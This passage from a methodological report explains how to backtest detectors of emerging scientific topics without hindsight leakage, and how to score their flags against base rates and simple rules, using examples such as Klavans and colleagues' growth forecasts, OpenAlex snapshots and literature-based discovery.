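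The training data did not have this protection. ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* describes a neural network trained on forecast years from 2015 to 2022. If the training examples used the 2025 clusters, as seems likely, they all had negative relative years. When ETO rebuilds the map, it also removes clusters with fewer than 50 papers and moves their papers elsewhere. With the 2025 clusters, a topic that had ten papers in 2015 would appear as a separate cluster only if it had reached 50 by 2025.

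ETO tested its model on a held-out 20% of the clusters instead of a later period, so the test data contain the same hindsight as the training data. The model's measured accuracy may therefore not carry over to live forecasts. The previous model, a simpler formula with four variables, had a precision of only about 10% over time. Leakage during its development is one of several possible reasons.

### Names that came later

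Search terms chosen today bring in hindsight because researchers often work on a technology before it has its lasting name. For example, PubMed had eight papers on the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir in July 2011, when the drug's rise began according to Gracia. All eight called it PSI-7977, its code name at the time.

A search for "sofosbuvir" finds no papers published by July 2011. If a detector counts only that word, the drug seems to appear suddenly when authors adopt the new name. Adding the drug's earlier code name, "PSI-7977", to the search corrects the count but introduces leakage, since the tester picked that code name over many others because the drug succeeded.

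Automatic labels can do the same thing less visibly. PubTator 3, a service that tags the drugs, genes and diseases mentioned in PubMed records, links different names to a single concept. It linked the abbreviation SOF to sofosbuvir, but in reproduction research SOF has meant synthetic oviductal fluid, a liquid for growing embryos, since the 1970s. Of the 34 records dated up to July 2011 that were tagged as sofosbuvir, 26 were about something else. Reading the oldest records tagged with a concept is a quick way to catch such mistakes.

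The safest approach is to draw all candidate terms from text published before the forecast date. A detector for July 2011 would have to find "PSI-7977" among the other code names in the literature. It may treat two names as the same topic only if a paper published before that date connects them. Lists of common words to exclude also have to come from the earlier text. A language model used to group terms may introduce knowledge from after the forecast date, because its training data may include later text.

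The tester still needs the later names to track what happened to each topic. These belong in a separate list that the detector cannot access.

### Archived copies

An archived copy solves the problems of both late papers and later labels, but few old copies are available. OpenAlex is a popular source for backtests because anyone can download all of it. OpenAlex's *Sync* explains that each free release, published in January, April, July and October, overwrites the previous one. Subscribers can download complete daily copies from dated folders. OpenAlex advises users who need to repeat an analysis to archive their own copy.

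A frozen folder of older files is also still available for free, according to OpenAlex's *Snapshot*. But OpenAlex opened only in 2022, so no copy can show the publication record as it stood in 2015.

Copies can differ greatly. In November 2025, OpenAlex replaced its underlying system and added 190 million works. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared works published in 2018–2024 in a copy from September 2025 and one from February 2026. The number of journal articles for 2018 hardly changed, but the number for 2024 rose by 3.2%. As a result, growth from 2023 to 2024 was 6.7% in the older copy and 8.3% in the newer one.

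Other changes were much larger. The number of records classed as conference publications fell by 42%, and the number from repositories rose more than sixfold. Some of this may be reclassification, but a detector run only on conference papers would still produce very different trends from the two copies. The number of references also rose, by 15% for journal articles from the engineering publisher IEEE, so even clusters built from the same papers could differ.

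OpenAlex also deletes records. It listed 510 million works in June 2026 and about 476 million in September. Between those dates, Meyer (2026) announced a clean-up of non-scholarly records and a list of every deleted work in *Track deleted work ids in the snapshot*. The list gives only an identifier and a deletion date for each work, so a tester cannot use it to restore the records. Subscribers can select records by the date OpenAlex created them, but this does not undo later corrections or bring back deleted works.

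Libraries sometimes keep old versions of databases that the owners overwrite. The State and University Library in Göttingen gives public access to both OpenAlex copies that Haupka compared. Its *Open Scholarly Data* also lists historical copies of Crossref, limited to journal articles. PubMed issues a full copy each year, followed by update files. Anyone planning a backtest for the late 2020s can start saving copies now.

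### Working without an archived copy

A tester who has no old copy of the database can approximate one by withholding the most recent papers from the detector. The Scopus figures from Klavans and colleagues show how far back the withheld papers need to go.

| Publication year | Papers by the January 2016 update | Papers by May 2018 | Present by January 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2,427,223 | 2,506,616 | 97% |
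| 2014 | 2,373,740 | 2,565,796 | 93% |
| 2015 | 1,688,949 | 2,449,566 | 69% |

For a forecast date in January 2016, if a detector uses only papers published by the end of 2014, about 93% or more of those papers were already in Scopus. Stopping at the end of 2013 raises this to 97% but removes another year of recent evidence. The true percentages are probably somewhat lower, since Elsevier continued to add papers after May 2018. PubMed needs a much shorter delay, perhaps three months.

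The detector must use the same delay in live operation. ETO, for example, bases forecasts from its July 2026 update on papers up to the end of 2025. Lead time should also run from the date when a user could have produced the flag, which in the Scopus example is January 2016, even though the newest paper is from 2014.

A tester can also simulate the missing papers by deleting a random 31% of the papers from the latest year and 7% from the year before. If the flags change a lot between repeated runs, the detector relies too heavily on data its users would not have had. The deletion rates should differ by field and type of publication wherever the tester can estimate them.

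The remedy for clusters is to build them separately for each forecast date. In *Tracking and Predicting Growth Areas in Science*, Small (2005) formed clusters for 1996–2001, 1997–2002 and 1998–2003, then linked those that continued from one period to the next. Each set used only papers from its own period, so later citations could not affect it.

Klavans and colleagues propose a method that would keep the clusters more stable. The tester first clusters all papers up to 2013, then adds those from 2014 and runs the algorithm again, with each older paper starting in its 2013 cluster. The algorithm can move papers and form new clusters where the links justify it. Repeating this every year would give a series of forecasts free of later citations, while allowing new topics to appear. They had not tried the method when they published the proposal in 2020.

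Finally, the tester should check the software for leakage, for example by running it once on the full data and once on data cut off at the forecast date. Any difference in the flags reveals leakage. Gracia found such leakage after a revised version of the detector had performed well in validation. The validation had used publication counts up to 2025 for every forecast date, so the detector could use the later fall in COVID-19 research when assessing topics from 2021. Without those later counts, the revised version did far worse than the one it was meant to replace, mostly in the pandemic years.

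## Choosing forecast dates, horizons and a final untouched test

Restoring the old record keeps later information away from the detector, but the tester has usually seen the outcomes. Each time the tester changes a setting after looking at the score, the outcomes influence the design a little more. After many rounds, a high score may show only that the detector suits one stretch of history. Testers usually guard against this by dividing the history into three periods and leaving the last one unused until the detector is finished.

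### Dividing the history

The tester uses the first period to build the detector, for example by working out how much weight to give each signal. The tester then uses the second period to compare versions and choose settings, such as the threshold for flagging a technology. The score that the tester reports comes from the third period. With a three-year horizon, the division might look like this.

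| Period | Forecast years | Outcome years |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 2003–2007 | 2006–2010 |
| Choosing settings | 2010–2012 | 2013–2015 |
| Final test | 2015–2018 | 2018–2021 |

The building period uses outcomes up to 2010, so nobody could have had the finished detector in 2008. Each period should therefore begin no earlier than the last outcome year of the period before it, and slow indexing can delay the start by another year or two. Once the settings are final, the tester may recalculate the weights using every outcome available by 2015, as a live user would.

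The final test is valid only once. If the tester adjusts the settings after a poor result, the third period has been used for tuning, like the second, and the next version needs to be tested on a period that nobody has examined.

Klavans and colleagues did not keep these periods apart. They calculated the weights of their four indicators from forecasts for 2013 and 2014, using outcomes from 2016 and 2017, then reported precision and recall for the same 2014 forecasts. In their older model, only the clusters for those two forecast years were free of later citations, so no year had both clean clusters and forecasts that weren't used to set the weights. This reuse probably has little effect on the score, because four weights can't fit much noise in 161,660 cases. Still, a user in 2014 would have had different weights. When Klavans and colleagues used forecasts for 2008 and 2009 instead, the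 weight for papers in top journals was 0.015, compared with 0.113 in the final formula.

### Why random cross-validation gives the wrong answer

In random cross-validation, the tester shuffles all the cases into, say, five groups, trains the detector on four and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been the test set. This works well for unrelated cases, such as photographs of different objects, but not for research topics observed over time, which are related to one another.

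The same topic can appear in both the training and the test data. If the detector learns that software-defined networks grew quickly from 2013 to 2016, it has most of the answer for 2014 to 2017. Keeping all the years of a topic in one group removes this overlap, but topics also grow together. A detector trained on half of the neural network topics of 2014, with their outcomes, learns that such topics were about to grow quickly and applies this to the other half, although no user in 2014 had that information. The Map of Science was tested on a held-out fifth of its clusters, so its test has this second weakness.

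A time-ordered split avoids both problems. *Science4Cast*, a 2021 competition to predict new links between concepts in AI research, used one. *Network-based link prediction of scientific concepts* (2022), one of the entries, describes the setup. Competitors received the concept network as it stood in 2014 and in 2017. For training, they had concept pairs with no link in 2014, labelled by whether each had gained one by 2017. They then had to rank a million pairs with no link in 2017 by how likely each was to gain one by 2020. The organisers withheld the 2020 answers.

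### Repeated forecast dates and overlapping windows

A detector can score unusually well or badly at a single forecast date because of what happened soon afterwards. A test run only from 2019 would cover the pandemic, and one run only from 2012 would cover the rise of deep learning. Repeating the test at several dates shows whether the detector performs consistently.

*Preclinical validation of therapeutic targets predicted by tensor factorization on heterogeneous graphs* evaluates Rosalind, a system that predicts which genes a drug for a given disease should act on. Its developers trained a separate version for each cutoff year and tested it on the following five years, so the version trained on data up to 2010 was tested on discoveries from 2011 to 2015. They also moved a five-year test window forward from 2005 and found that recall dropped, which they would have missed with a single window.

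Repeated dates provide less evidence than their number suggests if the outcome windows overlap. Forecasts for 2013 and 2014 with a three-year horizon share two of their three years of growth, so a boom in 2015 raises both scores. The number of separate windows is at most:

(last outcome year − first forecast year) ÷ horizon, rounded down

Klavans and colleagues evaluated well over a million forecasts, with forecast years from 2006 to 2015 and outcomes up to 2018. They had four separate windows by this formula.

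The margin of error depends on whether flags or forecast windows are treated as independent observations. Suppose a detector makes 1,500 flags in each of four separate windows, with precisions of 30%, 42%, 25% and 39%. The average is 34%. Treating all 6,000 flags as independent gives a 95% margin of about 1 percentage point either way. Treating each window as one observation gives a margin of 12 or 13 points, which is a better guide to how the detector might do in the next three years.

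### Time-slicing in literature-based discovery

Literature-based discovery, which looks for connections that no paper has yet stated, has the longest tradition of such tests. If some papers link a disease to a bodily process and others link that process to a drug, its software proposes the drug for the disease. Don Swanson, who founded the field, published several proposals in medical journals, including fish oil for Raynaud's disease and magnesium for migraine.

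For years, developers tested their literature-based discovery software by checking whether it could repeat Swanson's discoveries from older papers. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt (2008), in *Evaluation of Literature-Based Discovery Systems*, point out that developers who know the answer can tune their software until it produces that answer. The test also does not assess the other terms the software proposes. When Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt's own system, LitLinker, rediscovered magnesium for migraine, magnesium was one of 545 proposed terms.

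Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt instead used time-slicing. Hristovski and colleagues had earlier tried it on multiple sclerosis, with papers from 1990–1995 as the past and 1996–1999 as the future.

1. Divide MEDLINE, a database of medical papers, at a cutoff date. They chose 1 January 2004.
2. Run the system on the earlier papers to get a list of proposed terms for each disease.
3. Collect the answers. These are the drugs, chemicals, genes and molecular sequences that appear alongside the disease after the cutoff but never did before.
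4. Calculate precision and recall, and compare them with what random choices would achieve.

Their first test covered Alzheimer's disease, migraine and schizophrenia and followed the literature for 21 months. The second compared two methods of finding links, using ten randomly selected diseases followed for 31 months. Random selection was an improvement because nobody could pick diseases that suited a method. But both tests started from the same cutoff, so the first 21 months of the second test covered the same period as the entire first test.

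Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt call the resulting precision a lower bound because a connection published after the test ends counts as an error. If LitLinker proposes 200 terms and 30 of them appear within 21 months, precision is 15%. If another 15 appear in the next ten months, precision for the same list rises to 22.5%. Precision figures from tests of different lengths are therefore not comparable. *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery* describes a test that also has a single cutoff, at the end of 2005, but follows the literature for ten years, which gives 1,193,495 new pairs to find.

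The measured precision can also be too high, because two terms may appear in the same abstract without any real connection. Henry and McInnes (2019) warn in *Indirect association and ranking hypotheses for literature based discovery* that counting shared appearances brings in many false relationships. The measured precision is therefore a lower bound only if every later pairing is a genuine discovery. Software that extracts explicit statements, such as "drug treats disease", identifies relationships more accurately but misses more of them.

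### Predicting thermoelectric materials

*Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues, 2019) used many more cutoffs to test whether old abstracts already contained hints of which materials would turn out to be thermoelectric (able to convert heat into electricity).

Their method, Word2vec, gives every word a list of 200 numbers, called an embedding. It adjusts the numbers until each word's embedding is good at predicting the words around it, so words used in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. The software treats a chemical formula like any other word. If a formula's numbers closely match those of "thermoelectric", although the two have never appeared in the same abstract, the method predicts that the material is a thermoelectric. The numbers may match because the compound often appears near "chalcogenide"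 and "band gap", words that also surround known thermoelectrics.

Tshitoyan and colleagues collected 3.3 million abstracts and kept the 1.5 million about inorganic materials. They made 18 historical collections, each ending before a cutoff year from 2001 to 2018, and trained new embeddings on each. For every cutoff, they took the 50 highest-ranked materials that no abstract had yet linked to thermoelectrics, then counted the later abstracts that made the link.

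On average, a top-50 material was eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years. It was three times as likely as a random material with a band gap, which most thermoelectrics need. The threefold figure is the better measure of skill, because any chemist would first rule out materials without a band gap.

The top five predictions from abstracts published before 2009 show how slowly such forecasts can resolve.

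| Material | What happened by 2019 |
|---|---|
| CuGaTe₂ | Reported in 2012, now one of the best thermoelectrics |
| ReS₂ | Suggested as a good thermoelectric in 2016 |
| CdIn₂Te₄ | Suggested as a good thermoelectric in 2017 |
| HgZnTe | Not studied; contains toxic mercury |
| SmInO₃ | Not studied; contains expensive elements, and fell in the ranking |

With a five-year horizon, one of the five predictions was correct. With a ten-year horizon, three were.

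The same embeddings also worked for ferroelectric and photovoltaic materials and for topological insulators, although the phrase "topological insulator" was too rare to test before 2011. Tshitoyan and colleagues chose the software's settings by how well it solved word analogies, such as matching metals to their oxides, so they didn't tune it directly on the forecasts.

However, the 18 cutoffs provide less evidence than 18 independent tests would. Only those up to 2014 had a full five years of follow-up by the end of 2018, and the whole period contains only three non-overlapping five-year windows. Later cutoffs had higher success rates, which Tshitoyan and colleagues attribute to the larger collections of text. Growth in thermoelectric research could also raise success rates, because more materials would be tested each year regardless of what the software predicted.

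The outcome also measures scientists' attention, because a material counts as correct once an abstract mentions it with a thermoelectric keyword, even if it performs badly. Tshitoyan and colleagues searched by hand for the first 150 "unstudied" materials predicted from the full collection and found that 48 had already been studied in papers they had not collected. This supports the method's ability to recognise thermoelectrics, but it suggests that some of the historical successes were also already known before they appeared in the collected abstracts.

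Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, reran the test with a single forecast year, 2001, and about 100,000 candidate compounds. They added data on what each scientist had worked on, on the theory that people make discoveries close to their own expertise. Precision was on average twice that of the baselines. The gain makes sense for predicting what scientists will study next, which is different from predicting which materials will work.

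### Choosing the horizon

Forecasts with very short horizons mostly cover work that scientists have already finished. A paper that appears next year may describe experiments from last year, and the database may take another year to list it. Klavans and colleagues consider their kind of model unsuitable for forecasts less than two years ahead.

Short horizons also leave few successes to score. *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models* (2025) drew two million pairs of concepts that no paper had combined by the end of 2019. Papers combined 87 of these pairs in 2020, another 123 in 2021 and 97 more in 2022. A one-year horizon would have given 87 successes instead of 307 over three years.

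Long horizons are also difficult because research topics split, merge and change their names. Klavans and colleagues doubt that their forecasts would work beyond five years, since the structure of research seems to change faster than expected. They consider three to four years the best range. Their judgement concerns growth in publications, so a funder who wants to know about products in 15 years cannot simply adopt it.

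The horizon also limits how many tests we can run. Suppose a detector needs ten years of history, the database begins in 1996, and its latest complete year is 2024.

| Horizon | First forecast year | Last forecast year | Separate windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2006 | 2021 | 6 |
| 5 years | 2006 | 2019 | 3 |
| 10 years | 2006 | 2014 | 1 |

Topics flagged in recent forecast years may not have had time to succeed or fail. Counting a topic flagged in 2023 as a failure because it has no product by 2026 unfairly lowers precision. Leaving out only the unresolved topics is no better, because it keeps quick successes and drops slow ones. The tester should either exclude the whole forecast year or report the share of flags that had succeeded after one year, two years and so on, calculating each share only from flags at least that old. Tshitoyan and colleagues plotted their results this second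 way.

### Measuring lead time

Lead time is how long before general recognition the detector flagged a technology:

lead time = date of recognition − first date on which a user could have had the flag

Both the forecast date and the recognition date can be chosen in ways that exaggerate the lead time. Tshitoyan and colleagues say their method would have picked CuGaTe₂ four years before its publication in 2012. That prediction used papers published through the end of 2008, so it could have been available in January 2009 at the earliest, which makes the lead time between three and four years. If recognition is instead dated to 2019, when the material ranked among the best thermoelectrics, the lead time grows to about ten years. The choice of recognition milestone also made a large difference for the drug sofosbuvir.

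Before calculating anything, the tester should choose one type of recognition event for all topics, such as the first review article or the first product on sale. The tester also needs a rule for flags that vanish and return years later. Measuring lead time from the first flag rewards a detector that often switches its flags on and off, so it is safer to measure from the start of the unbroken run of flags that leads up to recognition.

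Average lead time can mislead because it leaves out the technologies a detector misses. Suppose detector A catches 10 of 20 technologies, each five years early. Detector B catches the same 10 equally early and the other 10 one year early. A's average is five years and B's is three, although B is better. A detector that flagged every topic as soon as it appeared would have the longest average lead time, so the average means little without precision and recall.

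### How trying many versions inflates the score

Imagine 20 versions of a detector that are all equally good, each with a true precision of 20%. With 100 flags each, chance moves the measured precision by about 4 percentage points in a typical test:

standard error = √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100) = 0.04

If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 versions will on average score about 1.9 standard errors too high, or between 27% and 28%. A tester who reports only this version will claim an improvement of more than a third, which will disappear on new data. Versions of one detector usually make similar errors, which reduces the effect, but developers often try far more than 20 versions.

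Trying many indicators also makes significance tests less reliable. If a tester tries 20 useless indicators at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks useful is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Seemingly minor technical settings can matter as much as the indicators. In *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs*, Wu, Barron and colleagues (2026) examined Sourati and Evans's method, which learns from random paths through a network of papers, authors and materials. Using more paths sometimes improved the predictions and sometimes made them worse, and the best number usually became clear only after the outcomes were known.

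Wu and colleagues looked for a way to choose the number of paths in advance. They ranked the materials once by closeness to the word "thermoelectric" and once by closeness to materials known to be thermoelectric before 2001. As they added paths, the two rankings agreed on more of the top materials. They chose the smallest number of paths at which agreement reached 99% of its maximum. On a broad measure of how many later discoveries the method found, this rule came within 1.86 percentage points, on average, of the choice made with hindsight. Picking the best setting after seeing the outcomes inflates a backtest's score by that difference, because a user forecasting at the time could not have known which setting was best.

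Klavans and colleagues tested ten indicators and kept four. They acknowledge that hindsight influenced the choice, because these four "worked" in their older model, but say they did not work backwards from particular successes or try to maximise the critical success index. Their final formula is simple, which also limits the effect of hindsight.

A closed test period reduces the risk of tuning a detector to the test data, but testers still know what happened in that period. Anyone who designs a detector today knows that deep learning and gene editing took off in the 2010s, and may favour signals that suit those technologies even without looking at the test data. Only forecasts of events that have not yet happened avoid this problem.

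### Published forecasts and their later scores

A published, dated forecast fixes the flags before anyone can know the outcomes. Several groups have issued such lists, but scores are much rarer.

| Forecast | Latest data used | Outcome due | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klavans and colleagues' ten computing topics | 2018 | 2021 | Promised; none appears to be public |
| DELPHI's papers from 2018 | 2019 | 2023 | None appears to be public |
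| CSET's growing research clusters | About 2021 | About 2024 | None for the list itself |
| Science4Cast | 2017 | 2020 | Scored in 2021 |

The list from Klavans and colleagues would be easy to score roughly, since it includes well-known topics such as generative adversarial networks, image captioning and few-shot learning. An exact score is harder because each topic is a cluster of papers, and somebody has to keep assigning new papers to the 2018 clusters until the outcome year is complete.

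CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same method on a larger scale. It forecast growth of at least 8% a year for 4,187 clusters, 597 of them related to AI. The closest available measure of accuracy is the precision of about 10% that ETO reported for its previous formula. If this was the formula from the 2020 paper, as seems likely, precision was much lower in live use than in the 2014 backtest, where it ranged from 20% to 46% by field. The two figures may rest on different thresholds and base rates, so the difference between them is only a rough measure of the drop.

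The supplement that Weis and Jacobson published lists 53 papers selected by DELPHI, though the list is usually described as having 50. They ranked the papers with measurements from 2018 and 2019. By then every paper on the list had at least 24 citations, and one, on combining data from single cells, had 1,040, so several of these forecasts were already likely to prove right. Weis and Jacobson also describe the list as a sample of DELPHI's selections but don't explain how they drew it. Even if every forecast on the list proved right, that would not establish the precision of the whole set.

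Science4Cast has a proper score, but it was a backtest with hidden answers, since the competition ran from August to November 2021, when the papers from 2020 were already public. *Predicting Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence with Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (Lu, 2022) describes the winning entry, which combined decision trees with a graph neural network. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) reports that, across several versions of the task, the best methods ranked a pair of concepts that later gained a link above a pair that did not in up to 93% of comparisons.

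Krenn and colleagues ran many checks for leakage, but one source remains. They drew the list of 64,719 concepts from papers published up to 2020, so the 2017 network could include concepts that became established only later. The answers are also public now, so later entrants can compare themselves with the original competitors but no longer face an untouched test. The baseline model from the 2025 materials study, for example, got a result on the same data that would have come second.

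VP Institute's *Tech Emergence Bibliography* lists background reading for the Tech Emergence Contest but no results. It includes one forecast that researchers later checked, a study of dye-sensitised solar cells revisited after ten years, and describes the forecast as validated by the revisit. Alan Porter co-wrote the revisit and had worked on earlier studies of the same technology, so an outside check would carry more weight. The European Commission's reports on weak signals could also be scored, but no systematic score appears to be public.

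To make a forecast easy to check, its makers should publish every flag, the full candidate list, the outcome rule and the scoring date. They should also save the topic definitions and name an outsider to do the scoring if they lose interest. A group that issues a new list each year has to score every list, because choosing the best one afterwards is the same mistake as choosing the best of 20 detectors.

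## Scoring the flags against base rates and simple rules

The final test produces four counts: correct flags, false alarms, misses, and topics rightly left unflagged. Whether these are good results depends on how rare success was among the topics and on how a much simpler method would have scored on the same topics.

### Accuracy and the critical success index

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, is as misleading in real tests as in the invented example of 10,000 topics. In the 2014 test by Klavans and colleagues, 172 of 3,261 computing communities met the growth condition. The method flagged about 258 communities, about 111 of them correctly, which leaves 147 false alarms and 61 misses. So 93.6% of its verdicts were right, compared with 94.7% for a method that never flagged anything.

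The critical success index (CSI) avoids this problem by ignoring the many topics that nobody flagged and that came to nothing:

CSI = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + false alarms + misses)

For computing, this gives 111 ÷ (111 + 147 + 61), or about 35%. The same figure follows from precision and recall:

1 ÷ CSI = 1 ÷ precision + 1 ÷ recall − 1

The 25% FUSE threshold comes from storm forecasts with a precision of 33% and a recall of 50%. If 100 major storms occur, forecasters correctly predict 50 and issue 150 warnings, 100 of them false alarms. The CSI is 50 ÷ (50 + 100 + 50), or 25%. The second formula gives the same result, 1 ÷ (3 + 2 − 1), or 25%.

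CSI does not correct for the base rate. A detector that flags every topic has no misses, and its CSI equals the base rate. In computing that would be about 5%, so a score of 35% shows skill. But if a quarter of all topics succeed, flagging every one of them reaches the FUSE threshold with no skill. A tester should therefore report the CSI with the base rate and the lift, which is precision divided by the base rate. The lift in computing was about 8, so flags were right about eight times as often as random picks.

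### Predicting exceptional growth from four indicators

Klavans and colleagues used two maps of the scientific literature, one of about 92,000 research communities and a later one of about 105,000. They set the threshold for exceptional growth at an 8% annual rise in a community's share of publications. This threshold comes from business portfolio analysis, which has long used 10% annual revenue growth to identify promising markets. The literature as a whole grows by about 2% a year, so a community whose share rises by 8% publishes roughly 10% more papers each year.

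They measured growth from the community's peak year, which is the year up to the forecast date in which its share was highest:

growth = (share in outcome year ÷ share in peak year)^(1 ÷ years between them) − 1

A community that was at its peak in 2014 had to raise its share by 26% by 2017. One that peaked in 2012 and had lost a fifth of its share by 2014 had to reach 47% above its old peak, which is 84% above its 2014 level. This rule stops a recovery from a temporary dip from counting as exceptional growth, but it also makes success much easier for communities at their peak. Being at the peak is one of the method's signals, so part of that signal's success is built into how the outcome is defined.

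To choose the signals, Klavans and colleagues used probit regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They kept four indicators:

- **Stage:** 1 ÷ (years since the peak + 1). A community at its peak gets 1, and one that peaked a year earlier gets 0.5.
- **Paper age:** the average of 1 ÷ (age + 1) for the community's papers from the past ten years, so a young literature scores high.
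- **Change in reference age:** how far the community has shifted towards citing newer work, compared with its own previous habits.
- **Top journals:** the number of its papers that year in the 250 journals with the highest citation scores.

Measures of size, such as the number of papers or references, added almost nothing to these four. Each indicator is expressed in standard deviations from the average, and the score is a weighted sum:

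score = 0.292 × stage + 0.473 × paper age + 0.100 × change in reference age + 0.113 × top journals

For software-defined networks in 2014, the four values were 3.47, 5.03, 0.54 and 3.12, which give a score of 3.80, the highest in computing. The community's share then grew by 46% a year. Seven more of the top ten computing communities met the growth condition, including the internet of things, at 55% a year. The two failures were the monitoring of household appliances' electricity use, which grew by 4.4% a year, and energy efficiency in mobile networks, which lost share. Precision was 80% for the top ten and 43% for the full list of flags, so an analyst with little time would do well to start with the highest scores.

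#### Results by field

The table covers the 2014 forecasts for communities with at least 20 papers that year. Klavans and colleagues report the counts, precision and recall, and the other columns follow from these by arithmetic.

| Field | Communities | Grew fast enough | Base rate | Precision | Recall | CSI | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 2,451 | 139 | 5.7% | 45.9% | 68.3% | 38% | 8 |
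| Computing | 3,261 | 172 | 5.3% | 42.9% | 64.5% | 35% | 8 |
| Biochemistry | 2,685 | 98 | 3.6% | 42.1% | 62.2% | 34% | 12 |
| Medicine | 5,466 | 113 | 2.1% | 35.4% | 51.3% | 27% | 17 |
| Basic physics | 877 | 10 | 1.1% | 35.7% | 50.0% | 26% | 31 |
| Engineering | 2,907 | 163 | 5.6% | 33.9% | 50.3% | 25% | 6 |
| Sustainability | 3,618 | 134 | 3.7% | 30.7% | 45.5% | 22% | 8 |
| Infectious disease | 971 | 21 | 2.2% | 31.0% | 42.9% | 22% | 14 |
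| Civics | 4,473 | 155 | 3.5% | 19.7% | 29.7% | 13% | 6 |

Six of the nine fields reached the FUSE threshold, some narrowly. The method detected 82 of the 163 growing communities in engineering and five of the ten in basic physics. One fewer detection in either field would have put that field's recall below half.

Civics, which includes politics, law, economics and management, did worst, with about 46 of its 233 flags correct. Klavans and colleagues suggest that growth in such subjects may show up earlier in the popular media and on the internet than in journals. They also observe that the method works best in fields whose papers are often cited by patents, though they do not claim that one causes the other.

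The ranking of the fields depends on the measure. Applied physics has a much higher CSI than medicine but only half the lift. Fast growth was rarer in medicine, so a precision of 35% was harder to achieve there. But lift can't exceed 1 divided by the base rate, so a detector can reach a lift of 17 where 2% of topics succeed but not where 20% do.

Across all nine fields, the method caught about 528 of the 1,005 growing communities, with a CSI of about 27%. This result depended on excluding communities with fewer than 20 papers. When Klavans and colleagues included them, neither of their maps reached a CSI of 25% in any year. The published accuracy therefore does not apply to these smaller topics. Klavans and colleagues argue that users don't care about topics so small, but someone who wants the earliest possible warning would.

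The method's results also varied widely within computing. It caught 21 of the 27 growing communities in networks research and two of five in mathematics. The paper's abstract states that 10 of 11 computing disciplines met the benchmark, but that count comes from the later map, which has leakage for 2014. On the earlier map, nine disciplines met the benchmark, and several of those had only five or six successes to find.

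#### The number of flags

Klavans and colleagues allowed 1.5 flags for every community that later grew, and the published figures imply that they applied this ratio separately to each field and discipline. Precision is therefore always two-thirds of recall, so a precision of 33%, a recall of 50% and a CSI of 25% are the same pass mark.

A user in 2014, who could not have known that number, might have got a lower CSI from the same ranking. For example, if the user had flagged 500 computing communities and caught 140 of the 172, the CSI would have been 26%. If the user had flagged only 100 and been right about 60, it would have been 28%. Both are well below the 35% obtained with hindsight.

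A tester can avoid this by setting the length of the list from base rates known at the forecast date, or by always flagging the same share of topics. ETO, for instance, flags about 5% of the clusters in its Map of Science. Reporting results for several list lengths is even more useful, because users differ in how many flags they can look into.

### How far a one-signal rule gets

A complex detector should beat a rule that anyone could apply by hand. One such rule, based on the signal used earlier to contrast recall with precision, flags every community whose share of publications is now at its peak. Klavans and colleagues do not score this rule, but they give the counts needed to score it for 2013, and the results below are calculated from those counts. The counts cover 27,302 communities with at least 20 papers, of which 1,177 met the growth condition.

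| Method | Flags | Correct | Precision | Recall | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every community | 27,302 | 1,177 | 4% | 100% | 4% |
| Flag those at their peak | 5,397 | 967 | 18% | 82% | 17% |
| Flag those at their peak this year or last | 7,776 | 1,126 | 14% | 96% | 14% |
| Flag a random 1,766 of those at their peak | 1,766 | about 316 | 18% | 27% | 12% |
| Four-indicator score, 2014 | about 1,490 | about 528 | 35% | 53% | 27% |

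The peak rule alone quadruples precision compared with random picks, but its list is long. The fourth row shows that list cut to 1.5 times the number of successes, the ratio that the four-indicator method used. At that length, adding the other three indicators roughly doubles both precision and recall. This is the best estimate of what the more complex method adds, but it is rough because the forecast years differ and Klavans and colleagues fitted the weights to these same two years.

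A precision figure can be impossible to interpret without a baseline. ETO, for example, reported a precision of about 10% for its earlier formula but did not give the base rate among that formula's candidates. In the data for the formula's 141-input replacement, fewer than 9% of clusters grew fast enough to qualify. If the old formula's candidates had a base rate close to 9%, its flags were hardly better than random picks, but if the rate was 4%, as in the 2014 backtest, they were right two and a half times as often.

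### Later versions of the method

*An improved practical approach to forecasting exceptional growth in research* (Boyack and Klavans, 2022) developed the method further. Its dataset, released as *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"* (2022), covers 20,747 communities as of 2016, with 81 candidate indicators and growth measured over three and four years. *Keeping Pace with the Frontier* (Murdick and Klavans, 2026) reports that this work met the FUSE benchmark in most fields. Better clusters contributed more to the gain than better indicators did.

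A further version smoothed the growth indicators over time and made separate forecasts for 26 fields, using the two best predictors in each. The accuracy score, presumably the CSI, rose from 32.2 to 39.6. Some of this gain may be luck, because the search covered 123 indicators, or 7,503 possible pairs, and the average field had only about 800 communities. Testing on a later forecast year would show how much of the gain lasts.

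Murdick and Klavans have since changed the outcome from exceptional growth to citations per paper. Their model explains 67% of the variation between communities in a map built from papers up to 2018, and 73% in one built from papers up to 2021. When they applied the 2021 equations to the 2018 communities, the equations explained 60%. This shows that the pattern is fairly stable, but forecasting requires applying equations from earlier data to later communities, which this test did not do. They consider the model good enough to separate high-impact areas from low-impact ones, but not to forecast individual breakthroughs.

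### ARBITER and the value of past momentum

ARBITER, the FUSE system that forecasts the use of technical terms in patents, also shows the importance of simple signals. Babko-Malaya and colleagues gave it more than 200 indicators, including how many inventors use a term, how often they cite earlier patents, and whether the text describes the technology as already in use. A Bayesian network, which updates the probability of an outcome as evidence comes in, combined 30 to 50 of these indicators to forecast a term's use three years ahead.

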